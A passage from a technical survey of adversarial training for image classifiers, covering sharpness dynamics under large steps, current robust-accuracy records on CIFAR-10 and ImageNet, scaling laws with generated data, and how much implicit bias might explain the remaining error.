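FGSM training can avoid collapse. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point near each image, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps input gradients aligned within the perturbation radius. RobustBench lists their networks at 43.2% and 43.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' larger PGD-trained network.

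Crude attacks have also been enough for more recent training at a larger scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet in two stages, a long one on small images and a short one at full resolution. With one PGD step in both stages, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 50.6%. Three steps in the second stage raised it to 52.5%, while more steps in the first stage made almost no difference. Useful robustness therefore doesn't require a nearly exact attack during training, but the margin theorems can't predict when a crude one will fail.

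### Sharpness under large steps

Under gradient flow, the loss never rises. Finite steps can raise it if the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of the weights, is too high. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In ordinary full-batch training of networks, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value, which is called the edge of stability.

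Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in adversarial training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with fewer than a million parameters, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They used full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss and FGSM attacks with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 to 4/255 or ℓ2 radii of 28/255 to 112/255.

Sharpness first rose, as in ordinary training, then oscillated and drifted down instead of staying near 2/η. The robust loss started to oscillate at about the same time but kept falling over longer periods. Feng and Paudice saw the same two stages with PGD, on SVHN, and with 600 or 800 training images.

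Adversarial training changes the training data at every step, but that alone does not explain the decline in sharpness. When the convolutional network was trained with small random perturbations instead of an attack, its sharpness behaved as in ordinary training.

They also analyzed a model with two weights, a and b, which predicts b(a + z) for an input z. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

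Without an attack, the prediction is ab, so the loss is zero if either weight is zero. From the large starting weights that Feng and Paudice use, training ends with a = 0 and a large b. The sharpness there is b², just below 2/η.

With an attack of radius ε, the worst prediction has size (|a| + ε)|b|, which is zero only if b is zero. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The weight a shrinks until its size is of order √η, and never grows beyond that order again.
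2. The weight b keeps shrinking. Once the worst error is small, each step multiplies b by 1 − η(|a| + ε)², which is always below 1.
3. In the limit b is zero, and the sharpness is (|a| + ε)².

For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the edge of stability is a sharpness of 200. If a ends at 0.1, the final sharpness is only 0.04. The attack alone doesn't guarantee low sharpness, because every point with b = 0 minimizes the robust loss, including points with large a and high sharpness. Gradient descent converges to a flat minimum, which is a small example of implicit bias.

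But the model becomes robust by ignoring its input, and a network that has to tell four classes apart can't do that. So the decline in real networks must have at least a partly different cause, and Feng and Paudice leave a general mechanism to future work. They also computed sharpness with the perturbed images held fixed, which leaves out the curvature that arises because the attack changes with the weights. They used radii below the usual 8/255 because they weren't trying to maximize robust accuracy. The experiments therefore show that large steps affect adversarial training differently, but not whether the flatter solutions are more robust on new images.

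### Robust accuracy today

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. MeanSparse later reached 75.28% on the same test, but the RobustBench leaderboard lowered the figure to 73.10% after a stronger attack. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% with a large vision transformer.

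On ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. The paper's network had a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion images.

Robust networks also lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate on clean images, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. None of the CIFAR-10 models in this July 2026 survey was newer than 2024.

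### What data, compute and ambiguous images contribute

Most of the recent progress has come from scale. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra compute improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues extended such scaling laws to include the quality of generated training images. They trained eight sizes of Wide ResNet on 5 million to 100 million images and fitted the test loss with

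$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Better images lower both B and E.

The fit suggests that the number of training images should grow about as fast as the size of the network. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters, by about one point with the same compute budget. The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect training images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024.

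Part of the remaining error comes from test images whose official labels no longer fit after the attack. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the perturbation had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. These invalid images account for about 7.3 of the 26.3 percentage points of error. The other 19.0 points come from images that people can still recognize.

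People averaged 90.5% on the whole test set, close to the predicted plateau. This figure assumes that they would have correctly classified the 7,371 images they did not classify, and it depends on three raters who knew the purpose of the study, so the agreement is suggestive but not strong confirmation.

Training data affect robust accuracy much more than invalid images do. Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same medium-sized transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with only the CIFAR-10 training set, 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated, and 73.6% when all of them were. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models generally have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet.

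### How much of the shortfall implicit bias could explain

Implicit bias can explain differences only between networks that fit the training data about equally well. It can't explain the 7.3 points from invalid images. Some of the other 19 points could come from training converging to a less robust network than the data allow.

The experiment with generated images suggests that such losses can be large when training uses only the original data. The image generator was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the 17-point gain required no new photographs. Adversarial training on the original images alone therefore leaves much of their useful information unused. But adding generated images changes the training objective, so the 17 points don't measure implicit bias. Some of the difference also comes from robust overfitting, because Wu, Song and colleagues always tested the last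 checkpoint.

Changing only the optimizer is a more direct test. For linear classifiers, sign descent and gradient descent can have different limits. Wu, Song and colleagues compared SGD with Lion, which updates the weights using signs, as sign descent does, but also uses momentum and weight decay. On a Wide ResNet trained with generated images, Lion reached 67.4% robust accuracy and SGD 67.3%. On the transformer, SGD failed to train well, reaching only 75.1% clean accuracy compared with 94.4% for Lion, so that gap doesn't reflect a choice between two good fits.

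The clearest measurement in networks is still the small MNIST experiment in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, where gradient descent and sign descent fitted the attacked training images equally well but differed in robustness on new images. The CIFAR-10 comparisons don't match the networks' robust training losses, so they don't show how much implicit bias contributes there.
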